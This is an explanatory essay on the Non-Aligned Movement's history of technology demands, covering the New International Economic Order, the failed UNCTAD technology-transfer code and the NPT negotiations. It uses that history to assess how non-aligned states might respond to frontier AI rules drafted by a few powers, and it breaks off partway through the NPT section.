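# The Non-Aligned Movement's Technology Demands and Frontier AI Rules Drafted by a Few Powers

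## What are the Non-Aligned Movement and a frontier AI regime?

The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) is a forum of 120 states not formally allied with a major power bloc. It began at a conference in Belgrade in 1961, and its members now include every state in Africa and make up nearly two-thirds of the United Nations. From the 1960s these states pressed the industrial powers for access to technology and a say in the rules that governed it. Their most ambitious attempt was the New International Economic Order (NIEO), a programme for trade, finance, industry and technology for which developing countries won UN General Assembly approval in 1974.

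In 2026 a few governments and companies were proposing rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all the companies that build these models are American or Chinese, so most countries would have to live with limits set by others on a technology they do not hold themselves. Non-aligned states have been in that position before and resisted. Whether they would do so again, and for the same reasons, depends partly on what the movement is and how much it can do.

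### From Bandung to Belgrade

In 1955 Indonesia's president, Sukarno, hosted a conference of Asian and African governments at Bandung. The conference's ten principles are still the admission standard for the Non-Aligned Movement, and the movement's working rules (2006), which its heads of state adopted at a summit in Havana, reproduce them in full. Several bear directly on technology rules: respect for sovereignty, the equality of all nations "large and small", no interference in another country's internal affairs, and no pressure on other countries. Another is that states should stay out of collective defence arrangements that serve the particular interests of a big power.

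Six years later Yugoslavia's Josip Broz Tito, Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser, India's Jawaharlal Nehru, Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah and Sukarno led the effort to convene the Belgrade conference. A preparatory meeting in Cairo that June had settled who qualified. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, a candidate needed an independent foreign policy, or at least a trend towards one, and a consistent record of supporting national independence movements. It also had to stay out of any multilateral military alliance "concluded in the context of Great Power conflicts". The same wording applied to bilateral military agreements and foreign bases, so a state could have either if great-power rivalry was not the reason for it.

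Non-alignment is different from neutrality. In international law, a neutral state stays out of a war between other states and gives neither side military help. Switzerland has made this a permanent commitment. Non-alignment is a peacetime foreign policy that carries no legal duties and does not require impartiality. A non-aligned state can buy arms from one bloc, vote with the other and denounce both. The Cairo criteria even required members to take sides, since backing independence movements meant opposing the colonial powers.

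The line between aligned and non-aligned countries was never very clear. Pakistan belonged to two US-backed alliances during the Cold War and joined the NAM only in 1979, the year the second of them collapsed. Cuba was a founding member and a close partner of the Soviet Union. Politicians also mix the terms "neutrality" and "non-alignment". At an anniversary meeting in Belgrade in September 2026, Ghana's president, John Dramani Mahama, called for "positive neutrality", meaning active diplomacy outside the competing blocs (Xinhua, *Belgrade meeting marks 65th anniversary of Non-Aligned Movement*, 2026). A member can therefore fill its data centres with American chips, or run its ministries on Chinese AI models, without breaking any of the movement's rules.

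### How the movement decides

The NAM has no constitution or permanent secretariat. Its highest body is the summit of heads of state or government, which is supposed to meet every three years, though more than four passed between Baku in 2019 and Kampala in 2024. The country that hosts a summit chairs the movement until the next one. Uganda has been chair since January 2024, and Uzbekistan is due to take over in 2027. The chair's foreign ministry and UN mission do the administrative work.

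Between summits, the Coordinating Bureau at the UN in New York handles the movement's business. Every member belongs to it, and the rules call for the ambassadors to meet monthly. Working groups handle particular subjects. Indonesia leads the disarmament group, and for years its diplomats have read out the movement's position in the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

The movement makes all decisions by consensus, which it takes to mean substantial agreement and which "does not require or imply unanimity". Members consult before a meeting, argue during it, and adopt a common text at the end. A government that dislikes a passage can enter a reservation, although the rules call for keeping reservations to a minimum. The rules also call for "every effort" to keep national positions in other forums in line with the movement's, but the movement has no means of enforcing this. Even the members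 who hold seats on the UN Security Council, who are supposed to act there as a caucus, coordinate "without prejudice to their sovereign rights".

The movement's looseness became clear after the Soviet Union sent troops into Afghanistan, a member state, in December 1979. When the General Assembly voted to condemn the intervention, 56 non-aligned states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 26 abstained. Cuba, which chaired the movement at the time, voted against.

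A speech on 23 September 2026 shows how the movement normally works. Uganda's foreign minister, Adonia Ayebare, spoke for all 120 members at a high-level UN meeting and called for a legally binding covenant on the right to development, according to *At UN, Uganda pushes for binding covenant on right to development* (Masaba, 2026). The movement could only ask for the covenant, because the General Assembly would have to negotiate and adopt it. Even then, it would bind only the states that ratified it.

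Leaders' interest in the movement has also varied. By NTI's count, 35 heads of state attended the 2012 summit and ten attended in 2016. A NAM text about AI would therefore be good evidence of the language most members can accept, but much weaker evidence of whether India or the United Arab Emirates would sign a treaty.

### The NAM, the G77, BRICS and the "Global South"

People often treat the NAM and the groups that overlap with it as interchangeable. One is the Group of 77 (G77), the developing countries' negotiating group on economic matters at the UN, which began in 1964 with 77 states and has 134 today. The NAM grew out of questions of war, blocs and colonial rule, while the G77 negotiates over trade, finance and development. The two have had a joint committee in New York since 1994. Technology concerns both groups because it affects both security and development.

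BRICS is a smaller group. Brazil, Russia, India and China started it, South Africa joined soon after, and an expansion from 2024 brought in several more non-aligned states. It has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or budget of its own. A second tier of "partner countries" may attend leaders' summits and endorse the declarations. The "Global South" is looser than any of these groups, and usually means the poorer or formerly colonised countries taken together. It has no membership list, so nobody can vote, sign or refuse in its name.

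The table gives the position of ten states that matter for AI rules, as of late 2026.

| State | NAM | G77 | BRICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Member (1961) | Member | Member |
| Indonesia | Member (1961) | Member | Member |
| Saudi Arabia | Member (1961) | Member | Disputed |
| Nigeria | Member (1964) | Member | Partner |
| United Arab Emirates | Member (1970) | Member | Member |
| Pakistan | Member (1979) | Member | Neither member nor partner |
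| South Africa | Member (1994) | Member | Member |
| Brazil | Observer | Member | Member |
| China | Observer | Disputed | Member |
| Kazakhstan | Observer | Not a member | Partner |

Saudi Arabia's membership in BRICS is unclear. The official BRICS website listed it among eleven members in 2025, when Brazil held the chair, and PIB, the Indian government's press bureau, listed the same eleven in 2026, when India held it. But Saudi Arabia has never clearly confirmed that it accepted the invitation to join, and Saudi reports at the time of the New Delhi summit in September 2026 still described it as an invited country.

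The other is China. The G77 lists it as a member, but China does not consider itself one, so the group issues its statements as "the Group of 77 and China". In the NAM, China is only an observer. Observers may attend the plenary and, with permission, address it, but they cannot take part in committees or working groups. China, a leading AI power, has helped write any BRICS declaration on AI and normally supports a joint G77 one, but it has no formal part in negotiating a NAM one.

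### What a frontier AI regime could do to other states

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers through training, in which they run huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjust the weights slightly at each step. Training requires compute, which means both computing power and the chips and data centres that supply it.

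Engineers measure training compute by counting arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs roughly

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Regulators can use such a number to set a threshold, the level above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the model in this example would fall just below the threshold. A threshold can also be based on capability, such as whether a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. A compute threshold has the advantage that regulators can apply it before a model exists, but it can cover more developers as compute gets cheaper. A threshold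 that covers only a few American and Chinese companies when diplomats set it may, some years later, cover a national laboratory in India or the Gulf.

Most frontier models stay on their developers' servers and users reach them over the internet, so the developer or its government can cut a user off at any time. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, then run and alter them on their own machines. No one can reliably recall those copies, which is the main attraction for countries worried about depending on a foreign supplier, but also the main problem for regulators worried about misuse.

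A frontier AI regime, then, means international rules that test, limit, license or slow the development or spread of frontier AI, together with whatever bodies apply them. Slowing it on purpose, so that safety work and institutions can keep up, goes by the name of pacing. For a state with no frontier developers of its own, a regime could have four effects:

- It could limit what the state may build. A cap on training runs would bind a future national laboratory, and also any foreign company that wanted to train a model in a data centre on the state's territory.
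- It could limit what the state may buy, whether chips, model weights or the use of a model over the internet. When those who hold a technology withhold it like this, through export controls, supplier agreements or company policy, the term is technology denial.
- It could subject the state to inspection, for example by having outsiders count the chips in its data centres or check what they are running.
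- It could give the state access to models, compute, money or training in return for accepting limits, an arrangement known as benefit-sharing.

Some of these effects depend more than others on the state's cooperation. Exporters can restrict sales under their own laws without the buyer's agreement. But inspectors can't normally enter a country without its permission, and a ban on large training runs is less effective if even one well-supplied country ignores it. A non-aligned state thus has more leverage over building and inspection than over purchases.

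Some forms of access also give the recipient much more than others. A company that lets customers use a model on its servers is providing a service. Technology transfer means passing on equipment, designs, rights and know-how so that the recipient can use and adapt the technology itself. A government that wants transfer may regard a subscription to a service as a poor substitute.

### What would count as resistance

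A state resists a frontier AI regime if it refuses to join when membership is open to it, joins only on conditions that change or suspend one of its duties, votes against the regime in an international body, or hosts what the regime's members have banned, for example by offering a site for a training run above the threshold. These actions are easier to check than speeches, which are a poor measure on their own because diplomats complain about most agreements, including ones they later sign.

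These are not equally serious. A state that joins with a reservation about inspections has accepted most of the agreement. One that hosts prohibited training could defeat the agreement's purpose, even if it never casts a hostile vote. Some behaviour should not count at all without further evidence. An abstention can mean indecision, and a small foreign ministry may fail to ratify a treaty because it has few lawyers and many treaties to handle.

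The claim that states resist on the *same grounds* as before is narrower. It requires a state to object for at least one reason that recurs in the movement's older disputes over technology: the rules let some countries keep what others must give up, they withhold what poorer countries need for development, a few powers wrote them, or they intrude on sovereignty. The state should give that reason officially, in an explanation of vote, a reservation or a negotiating position.

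A government's stated reasons can hide other ones, though. It might talk about equality while protecting a profitable data-centre business or doing a favour for Washington or Beijing. One check is to ask whether it would still object if the offending feature were removed. Suppose a state rejects a cap on training because American and Chinese companies are exempt. If it would accept the same cap once those companies were included, its objection is the old one about unequal rules. If it would still refuse, it has some other reason.

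If US allies without frontier developers refuse the same clauses at the same rate, then lacking the technology explains the refusals better than non-alignment does. If most non-aligned states unconditionally joined a regime with these features, the prediction of resistance would be wrong.

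## What did the movement demand on technology in the 1970s, and what did it get?

Non-aligned governments spent much of the 1970s trying to change the terms on which poorer countries could obtain industrial technology. They won large majorities for the idea at the UN, but never got most of the rules and money they asked for.

### From Algiers to the General Assembly

The movement's fourth summit met in Algiers from 5 to 9 September 1973. This turned out to be a good time for such a demand because, for once, a group of developing countries controlled something the industrial powers could not do without. *The Economic Declaration of the Algiers Summit Meeting September 1973* (Rogers, 1976) notes that oil producers were by then clearly about to bargain over the price of their main export. In October the Arab members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) raised it sharply,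 and by January 1974 crude oil cost about four times as much as before.

Algeria circulated the summit's declarations at the UN that November, and its president, Houari Boumediene, asked for a special session of the General Assembly on raw materials and development. When it opened in April 1974, he told the Assembly that the session reflected the concerns of the Algiers summit.

On 1 May 1974, the UN General Assembly approved two texts without a vote, a Programme of Action and the *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order*. The Declaration endorsed "access to the achievements of modern science and technology" for developing countries, along with help in creating their own technology. The more specific Programme called for an international code of conduct on technology transfer, access "on improved terms", more support for research, and changes in commercial practice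 "to prevent abuse of the rights of sellers". But this whole list came under the words "All efforts should be made", so even read literally, the text required governments only to try.

The UN General Assembly then adopted the *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States* on 12 December 1974, this time by a vote of 120 to 6, with 10 abstentions. Article 13 entitles every state to share in scientific and technological progress for its development, but states must also respect the rights of those who hold and supply the technology. Article 10 gives all states a right to take part in decisions on world economic problems.

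The United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany, Belgium, Denmark and Luxembourg voted against the Charter. They objected mainly to Article 2, which let a state that nationalised foreign property settle the compensation under its own law. Japan, France, Italy, Canada and the Netherlands were among the ten countries that abstained. Most of the companies whose technology the 120 supporting countries wanted were based in the sixteen that voted against or abstained.

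The General Assembly was an obvious place to start, because each state has one vote there. UN membership grew from 51 at the founding to 110 by 1962, and most of the new members were developing countries, as the historian Nils Gilman (2015) explains in *The New International Economic Order*. But the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. To change what a company in Frankfurt or New Jersey could put in a contract, developing countries needed either their own laws or a text that the company's home government would apply.

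### Why licences mattered

The economic argument began with Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist, and Hans Singer, a German-born British one, who argued that the prices of raw materials tend to fall over time relative to those of manufactured goods. A country that exports cocoa and imports tractors then has to sell more and more cocoa for each tractor. The remedy was to manufacture at home, which required designs and know-how that mostly belonged to foreign companies. Prebisch later became the first head of the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), where the G77 had formed. UNCTAD became the main body developing these ideas.

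Patents were part of the problem. A patent lets its holder stop anyone else from using an invention in a particular country for a number of years. A UN study in the mid-1970s estimated that foreigners held about five-sixths of the patents developing countries had granted, and used fewer than one in ten of those they held for local production. The unused patents could still keep local manufacturers out of the market.

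Buyers usually gained access to a technology through a licence, meaning permission to use the invention, often with the know-how to make it work. A buyer can't fully judge know-how before paying for it, because a seller who revealed it would have little left to sell. Suppliers also tended to sell patents, machinery, ingredients and technicians' services as one package, which hid the price of each part.

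UNCTAD's *Draft International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1988) includes a report on the campaign's origins by five legal experts from Argentina, Brazil, Ghana, Switzerland and the United States. They wrote that during the late 1950s and 1960s, officials in some developing countries came to see certain contract terms as abusive, and blamed unequal bargaining power or a lack of regulation. Several governments acted at home first. An early survey by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, reproduced an Argentine law and a set of common rules on foreign capital, patents, licences and royalties. But a country that acted alone could lose suppliers to a neighbour with looser rules, which was a good reason to want international rules.

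### What the code of conduct would have done

Pugwash, an international movement of scientists, wrote an early draft of the code. G. Oldham recalls in STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD-III, Santiago* that Western governments rejected it. Government experts began again in 1976, and a UN conference took over in 1978.

By June 1985 the conference had held six sessions. UNCTAD's *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1985) records the result, using brackets and asterisks to mark the wording that the G77, the Western countries (Group B) and the Soviet group (Group D) each wanted. All sides agreed on a surprising amount of the text, which has no brackets. They accepted, for example, that technology transfer means passing on "systematic knowledge" for making a product, applying a process or providing a service, and that merely selling or leasing goods does not count.

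The most important part was chapter 4, a list of restrictive practices that parties to a licence should avoid. Such practices could hide part of the price of a technology. Suppose a drug maker in Kenya licenses a process for making an antibiotic from a European company. The Kenyan company sells $10 million of the drug a year and pays a 5% royalty, or $500,000. It must also buy the active ingredient from the European company for $3 million a year, though other suppliers charge $2 million. The extra $1 million is effectively a payment for the technology, which brings its price to $1.5 million a year. A Kenyan official who looked only at the royalty would miss two-thirds of that.

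The table compares each of the licence's other clauses with the draft code, using the compromise wording that the conference president proposed in 1985.

| Clause in the licence | Treatment in the draft code |
|---|---|
| The Kenyan company must buy the ingredient from the licensor | Avoid, unless this protects the quality of a product with the licensor's trade mark or a guaranteed level of performance, and specifying the ingredient is not a workable alternative |
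| It must hand over its own improvements, exclusively and for nothing | Avoid |
| It may not challenge the patent in court | Avoid |
| It may not adapt the process to local conditions | Avoid, if the company adapts it at its own risk and without the licensor's name |
| It may not export the drug | Avoid, with exceptions such as countries where another company holds an exclusive licence |
| It must pay for the patent for 15 years, although the patent expires after 8 | Avoid, but other law decides whether payments for separate know-how can continue |

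The main list had fourteen practices. The G77 wanted six more, including excessively long contracts and limits on how much the buyer could produce. The Soviet group supported five of the six, but the conference set all six aside for a later review.

None of these clauses would have been unlawful in every case. The introductory paragraph of chapter 4 was supposed to say when a practice became unacceptable, but negotiators never agreed on it. Western governments, thinking in terms of competition law, regarded licences as useful even though they always restrict the buyer to some degree. They objected only when a restriction went further than the licensor needed and significantly reduced competition. Developing countries wanted to judge a restriction by whether it harmed development in the buyer's country.

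The export ban shows how much the choice of test mattered. If the Kenyan company is one small producer among many, keeping it out of Uganda and Tanzania hardly affects competition in antibiotics, so the ban would probably pass the Western test. It would probably fail the other test, because Kenya loses the exports.

### The three disputes that sank it

The first dispute was over whether the code should be legally binding. The G77 wanted a treaty, and proposed a preamble stating that a legally binding instrument was "the only form capable of effectively regulating the transfer of technology". Western governments offered guidelines. The Soviet group wanted states to make their enterprises conform to the code, but its version of the preamble left out the words "legally binding". In 1985 the conference president suggested adopting "universally acceptable recommendations" and holding another conference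 after five years to reconsider their legal status. Even the supervisory body that all sides had accepted could not judge the conduct of a particular company or government.

On **applicable law**, developing countries originally wanted the law and courts of the buyer's country to govern every licence. Western countries wanted the parties to choose the law themselves and to take disputes to private arbitrators. By 1985 the G77's own text let the parties choose, if the buyer's national law allowed it and their choice did not override public policy in the countries concerned. The Soviet group preferred to preserve the binding rules of whichever court heard the case. The legal experts thought everyone could accept the president's compromise on this chapter.

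**Dealings inside a multinational** were much harder to agree on. Suppose the Kenyan drug maker is a subsidiary of the European company. The inflated price of the ingredient then moves profit from Kenya to the parent, and there is no independent buyer to complain. The G77 wanted the same list of practices to apply, judged by the host country's laws and development policies. Western governments replied that a parent and its subsidiary do not compete, so restrictions between them are normal business management unless they abuse a dominant market position.

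The talks broke down over this point early on 1 June 1985. Chakravarthi Raghavan (1985) reported in *Technology Code Negotiations Fail* that negotiators had found a tentative formula the night before, which would have allowed restrictions between related companies if they complied with the host country's laws and declared development policies. G77 sources told Raghavan that the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States had refused it. The official draft confirms that the formula was under negotiation and still in brackets, but only the G77 side's account identifies the countries that blocked it.

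The Soviet group also had a political concern, because Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a joint committee known as CoCom. One of the three titles under discussion for chapter 4 was "Exclusion of political discrimination and restrictive business practices", and the agreed principles included co-operation "irrespective of any differences in political, economic and social systems". But the code would have done little to stop governments from withholding technology, since nearly all of its detailed rules covered the terms of a sale once the seller had agreed to it. Rich countries would have had to ease access to privately held technology only "to the extent practicable".

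The talks had been slowing since 1980. The legal experts did not say why, but they described changes during the decade that any further negotiations would have to take into account. Heavy debts, weak growth and low investment had helped push some developing countries to relax their controls and encourage foreign investment. Meanwhile, rich countries were extending intellectual property protection to software, biotechnology and chip designs, and becoming more tolerant of restrictive licences under their competition laws.

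They had also found a better forum in the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations, which began in 1986 and included intellectual property. There they could offer access to their markets in return for stronger patents. In January 1989 the G77's spokesman, Luis Luna of Colombia, urged them to finish the code instead (Raghavan, 1989, *G77 Assail TRIPs Moves, Urge Finalisation of Code*). Three years later an UNCTAD conference recognised that the conditions for full agreement did not exist, according to a 1995 UNCTAD report to the General Assembly.

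### Patents and the Vienna fund

Developing countries also tried to change patent law. The Paris Convention of 1883 sets basic patent rules for its members. Article 5A lets a government issue a compulsory licence if a patent's owner has failed to use the patent in that country. The licence allows a local company to use the invention without the owner's consent. The government has to wait at least three years after granting the patent, however, and the licence must be non-exclusive, which means the owner can still enter the market and undercut the local company. That risk may deter a manufacturer that would have to build a factory first.

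The G77 therefore asked for exclusive compulsory licences, which would bar even the patent's owner from using the invention for a time. A conference to revise the treaty opened in Geneva in February 1980 and moved to Nairobi in 1981. Delegates in Nairobi came close to accepting such licences for developing countries, over American objections, but two more sessions in Geneva ended without agreement. The conference last met in 1984 and never produced a revised treaty.

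The G77 took its campaign for money to the UN conference on science and technology for development, held in Vienna in August 1979. It asked for a fund that would reach $2 billion by 1985 and $4 billion by 1990. Rich countries agreed to an interim fund with a voluntary target of $250 million for its first two years. They then pledged between $35 million and $50 million, depending on the cut-off date, which was at most a fifth of the agreed target and a fortieth of what the G77 had wanted by 1985.

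The fund's failure is easier to interpret than the code's. Negotiators in Vienna had agreed to a fund and set a figure for it, so no deep legal disagreement remained. Contributions were voluntary, and donors decided not to make them.

### Why did the campaign fail?

Historians have offered several explanations, which are easier to assess for technology alone than for the NIEO as a whole because the code left a detailed record.

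Oil seems never to have given developing countries much leverage over technology, so losing that leverage probably doesn't explain why the code talks failed. Venezuela's president, Carlos Andrés Pérez, wrote in November 1974 that raw materials were now "worth just as much as capital and technology", and that producers should use the opportunity to reach lasting agreements. But to use oil this way, exporters would have had to risk their own sales and investments for the sake of better licences in Kenya or Peru. Oil prices also rose steeply again in 1979 and 1980, just as the talks were slowing down, and collapsed only in 1986, after the talks had failed.

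The higher oil price also divided the G77. Importers in the group had to pay it too, while newly rich exporters had less reason to favour redistribution, as Gilman points out. According to the *Humanity* article *The New International Economic Order, Interdependence, and Globalization*, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger expressed sympathy with the coalition's general aims while working to divide it and block its most threatening proposals. The United States also preferred to negotiate issue by issue, which stretched small delegations and weakened their unity, according to *The New International Economic Order stumbled once before* by Share The World's Resources.

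Disunity explains less about the code, though, because the G77 was still submitting joint texts in May 1985, more than a decade after the oil shock. Its members may have privately stopped caring about the code, but the official record does not show it.

The debt crisis is a better explanation for the timing. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply from 1979 to stop inflation, which made foreign debt more expensive to service. Michael Franczak, in *Our Planet* (2023), calls this the "knockout punch" for the NIEO. Mexico could no longer pay its creditors in 1982, and other debtors followed. Governments that needed new loans and foreign factories couldn't easily threaten the companies that might build them. Some countries had been in trouble for longer. Jamaica's prime minister, Michael Manley, a leading advocate of the NIEO, had to accept the International Monetary Fund's conditions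 in 1977, as the political theorist Adom Getachew recalls in *When Jamaica Led the Postcolonial Fight Against Exploitation* (2019).

But the debt crisis can't have caused the earlier resistance. Gilman notes that Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, could see by 1977 that the North would make no major concessions. This supports Umut Özsu's account in *The NIEO as Law*, which mainly blames concerted opposition from the North. Northern governments did differ in tone. Kissinger wanted to pacify the South with limited concessions on trade and aid, while the Treasury secretary, William Simon, opposed even those. Jimmy Carter's administration talked about basic human needs, which the G77 correctly saw as an attempt to change the subject from global rules to poverty within countries. Ronald Reagan ended the discussion at a summit in Cancún in October 1981. No American administration in this period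 accepted international rules that would bind American companies.

The code is strong evidence for this view because the G77 gave up so much. By the last session, the texts under negotiation left out the G77's six extra practices and its original demand that the buyer's law apply, and the president's draft made the whole code voluntary. If Raghavan's sources were right, three Western governments still refused a clause that only asked multinationals to follow the host country's laws and policies in their internal dealings.

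Finally, the **economics had weaknesses**. Critics objected that a supplier who loses one way of charging will find another. If the code had stopped the European company from overcharging for the ingredient, the company could have raised the royalty from 5% to 15% and collected the same $1.5 million. It could also have licensed a company in another country, or refused to license anyone. Still, a visible royalty is easier to bargain over than a hidden one, and a government can compare it with what others pay. Japan and South Korea screened foreign licences during years of very fast industrial growth, so regulation did not always drive technology away. But they could offer suppliers attractive markets and capable manufacturers, which many G77 members could not.

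The programme also had a legal contradiction, which Gilman finds in the work of its main theorist, the Algerian jurist Mohammed Bedjaoui. Developing countries claimed absolute sovereignty over their own economies but wanted international law to override the economic choices of rich countries. Western governments could and did claim sovereignty as well.

Northern refusal was probably the main reason the demands failed, and the debt crisis removed the chance of a second attempt. Refusal worked because the G77's demands required Northern cooperation. A majority can pass a resolution without the states that vote against it, but it can't make their companies share know-how or their treasuries pay into a fund. Developing countries didn't have enough leverage to force Northern states to cooperate.

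### What survived

Developing countries moved closer to some of the movement's economic goals by other means. By Gilman's figures, the advanced economies' share of world output fell from 80% at the time of the Declaration to 57% in 2009, while the share of the South's leading economies rose to nearly 40%. China and India account for much of this shift. If they are excluded, global inequality increased during the same era of open markets, according to Franczak. Both countries kept a large role for the state, so neither the NIEO's supporters nor its opponents can easily cite the result as evidence for their side.

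The work on restrictive practices had a few lasting effects on international rules. In 1980 the General Assembly adopted a related, voluntary set of principles on restrictive business practices. Governments also kept the right to screen licences under their own laws, although by the late 1980s some developing countries were applying those laws much less strictly. *International technology transfer*, edited by Patel, Roffe and Yusuf (2000), is the main history of the negotiations and their aftermath. All three editors had worked for UNCTAD, so it is largely an insider account.

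The most important successor, the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), went in nearly the opposite direction. It came out of the Uruguay Round in 1994 and is binding, and World Trade Organization members can enforce it against one another with trade sanctions. It requires at least twenty years of patent protection. Article 31 also requires compulsory licences to be non-exclusive, which settled the Nairobi argument in the patent owners' favour. Developing countries accepted the agreement as part of a larger trade package.

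A little of the UNCTAD code survived in TRIPS. Article 40 allows, but does not require, governments to act against licence terms that harm competition, the test Western countries had favoured. Three of its examples resemble items on the UNCTAD list: exclusive rights to the buyer's improvements, bans on challenging a patent, and forced purchase of a package.

Article 66.2 is the closest thing to the old demand for technology transfer. It obliges developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least-developed countries, so that these can build "a sound and viable technological base". This is a legal duty, which is more than the NIEO texts achieved. But it covers only the countries on the UN's list of the least developed, which does not include India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan or Kenya. The article also sets no amount and does not require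 that any technology arrive. Since 2003, developed countries have had to report each year on what they do under it, and the recipients have often complained that the reports are full of ordinary aid projects.

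## How did non-aligned states respond to nuclear rules drafted by the superpowers?

Rich countries blocked the technology-transfer code just by refusing to cooperate with it. In the nuclear negotiations of 1965 to 1968, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted something only other countries could give them, a promise from every country without nuclear weapons not to build any. The two superpowers drafted the resulting agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and almost every non-aligned state eventually joined it.

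### The principles of 1965

The negotiations took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which the American and Soviet delegates chaired jointly. Five members came from each Cold War alliance (though France never took its seat) and eight from neither. These eight called themselves non-aligned, but only Burma, Ethiopia, India, Nigeria and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) belonged to the NAM. Brazil and Mexico were observers in the movement, and Sweden was a neutral country outside it.

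The United States presented its first draft in August 1965, and the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (1965) attached it to that year's report. The draft barred nuclear states from passing on weapons and other states from making them. It had no article on disarmament or on peaceful nuclear technology. A Soviet draft followed in September. The superpowers disagreed mainly about NATO, because Moscow wanted to rule out any West German share in the control of nuclear weapons.

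In a joint memorandum of 15 September, the eight non-aligned states called a non-proliferation treaty "not an end in itself but only a means to an end", the end being disarmament. They wanted the ban to be "coupled with or followed by" tangible steps to halt the arms race and reduce stockpiles. This wording left open whether the nuclear powers had to take those steps alongside the ban or could take them afterwards.

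The eight then took a text of their own to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. One delegate there accepted that any treaty had to start from agreement between the nuclear powers, but thought it vital to consider the views of the others, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1372nd Meeting* (1965). The eight's text became resolution 2028, which the Assembly adopted that November by 93 votes to none, with five abstentions. It set five principles for a treaty:

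- It should have no loopholes.
- It should embody "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.
- It should be a step towards disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular.
- It should have workable provisions to make it effective.
- It should leave regions free to ban nuclear weapons from their own territory.

Both superpowers voted for this, which was easy enough because nobody had defined the balance.

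### What the non-nuclear states changed

The superpowers submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967. They left Article III, on inspections, blank because they had not agreed on it, and mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. The other members then proposed amendments, which the United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters* lists by country. The superpowers revised the text in January 1968, in March, and on 31 May, during the General Assembly's debate. The table compares the 1967 drafts with the final treaty.

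| Subject | Drafts of August 1967 | What other members asked for | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Blank | Sweden: apply them gradually to the nuclear powers' civilian plants too | Compulsory for non-nuclear states only |
| Peaceful technology | A right to use it and exchange information | Mexico: firm commitments in the articles | A duty to help, covering equipment and materials as well as information |
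| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Benefits promised in the preamble | Brazil and India: a right to make the devices | Access to the benefits, but no right to make the devices |
| Disarmament | An intention in the preamble | Brazil, India, Mexico and Romania: firmer commitments by the nuclear powers | A duty to negotiate in good faith |
| Protection from nuclear attack | Nothing | Egypt, India, Nigeria and Romania: guarantees | Nothing in the treaty, but a separate Security Council resolution |
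| Review | One conference after five years | Sweden: further conferences every five years if a majority wants them | Accepted |

Mexico's delegate, Antonio Gómez Robledo, was pleased that the superpowers had adopted almost all of Mexico's amendments on peaceful technology and had accepted its clause on regional treaties in full. But he called Article VI, on disarmament, little more than "a declaration of good intentions". Both remarks are in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixty-Fifth Meeting* (1968).

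A week earlier, Sweden's Alva Myrdal had suggested two small changes to the same article, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting* (1968). She wanted negotiations "at an early date" and the word "nuclear" before "disarmament". The final text includes both. But she had already failed to secure equal inspections, or a rule against selling uranium to the nuclear powers without safeguards against military use. She thought such a rule would have stopped countries like Sweden from unknowingly contributing to other countries' bombs.

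The superpowers made their last changes to the treaty to win votes in New York, extending Article IV to cover equipment and materials and adding a reference to the needs of developing regions. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968) dismissed these concessions as "more apparent than real", a pretext for delegations that were under heavy American and Soviet pressure to give in. France had decided not to sign, so it had a reason to belittle them. Still, non-aligned governments quoted the new words in Article IV for the next fifty years, which suggests that the concession had some value to them.

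### The bargain, article by article

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has two classes of members. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it builds nuclear weapons later.

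Under Article II, non-nuclear members renounce nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices. Under Article III, they accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that they are not diverting material from peaceful uses to weapons. The text that the IAEA printed in 1968 required the first members to open talks with the agency within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to bring an agreement into effect within 18 months of starting those talks.

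Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, so long as a state respects the ban on weapons. All members must facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. But much of that equipment can also be used to make weapons. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a typical bomb about 90%. The early stages of enrichment take the most effort because the plant has to process so much unwanted material. Reaching 4% takes roughly two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. A country with a plant for reactor fuel can therefore make bomb material fairly quickly if it breaks its promise.

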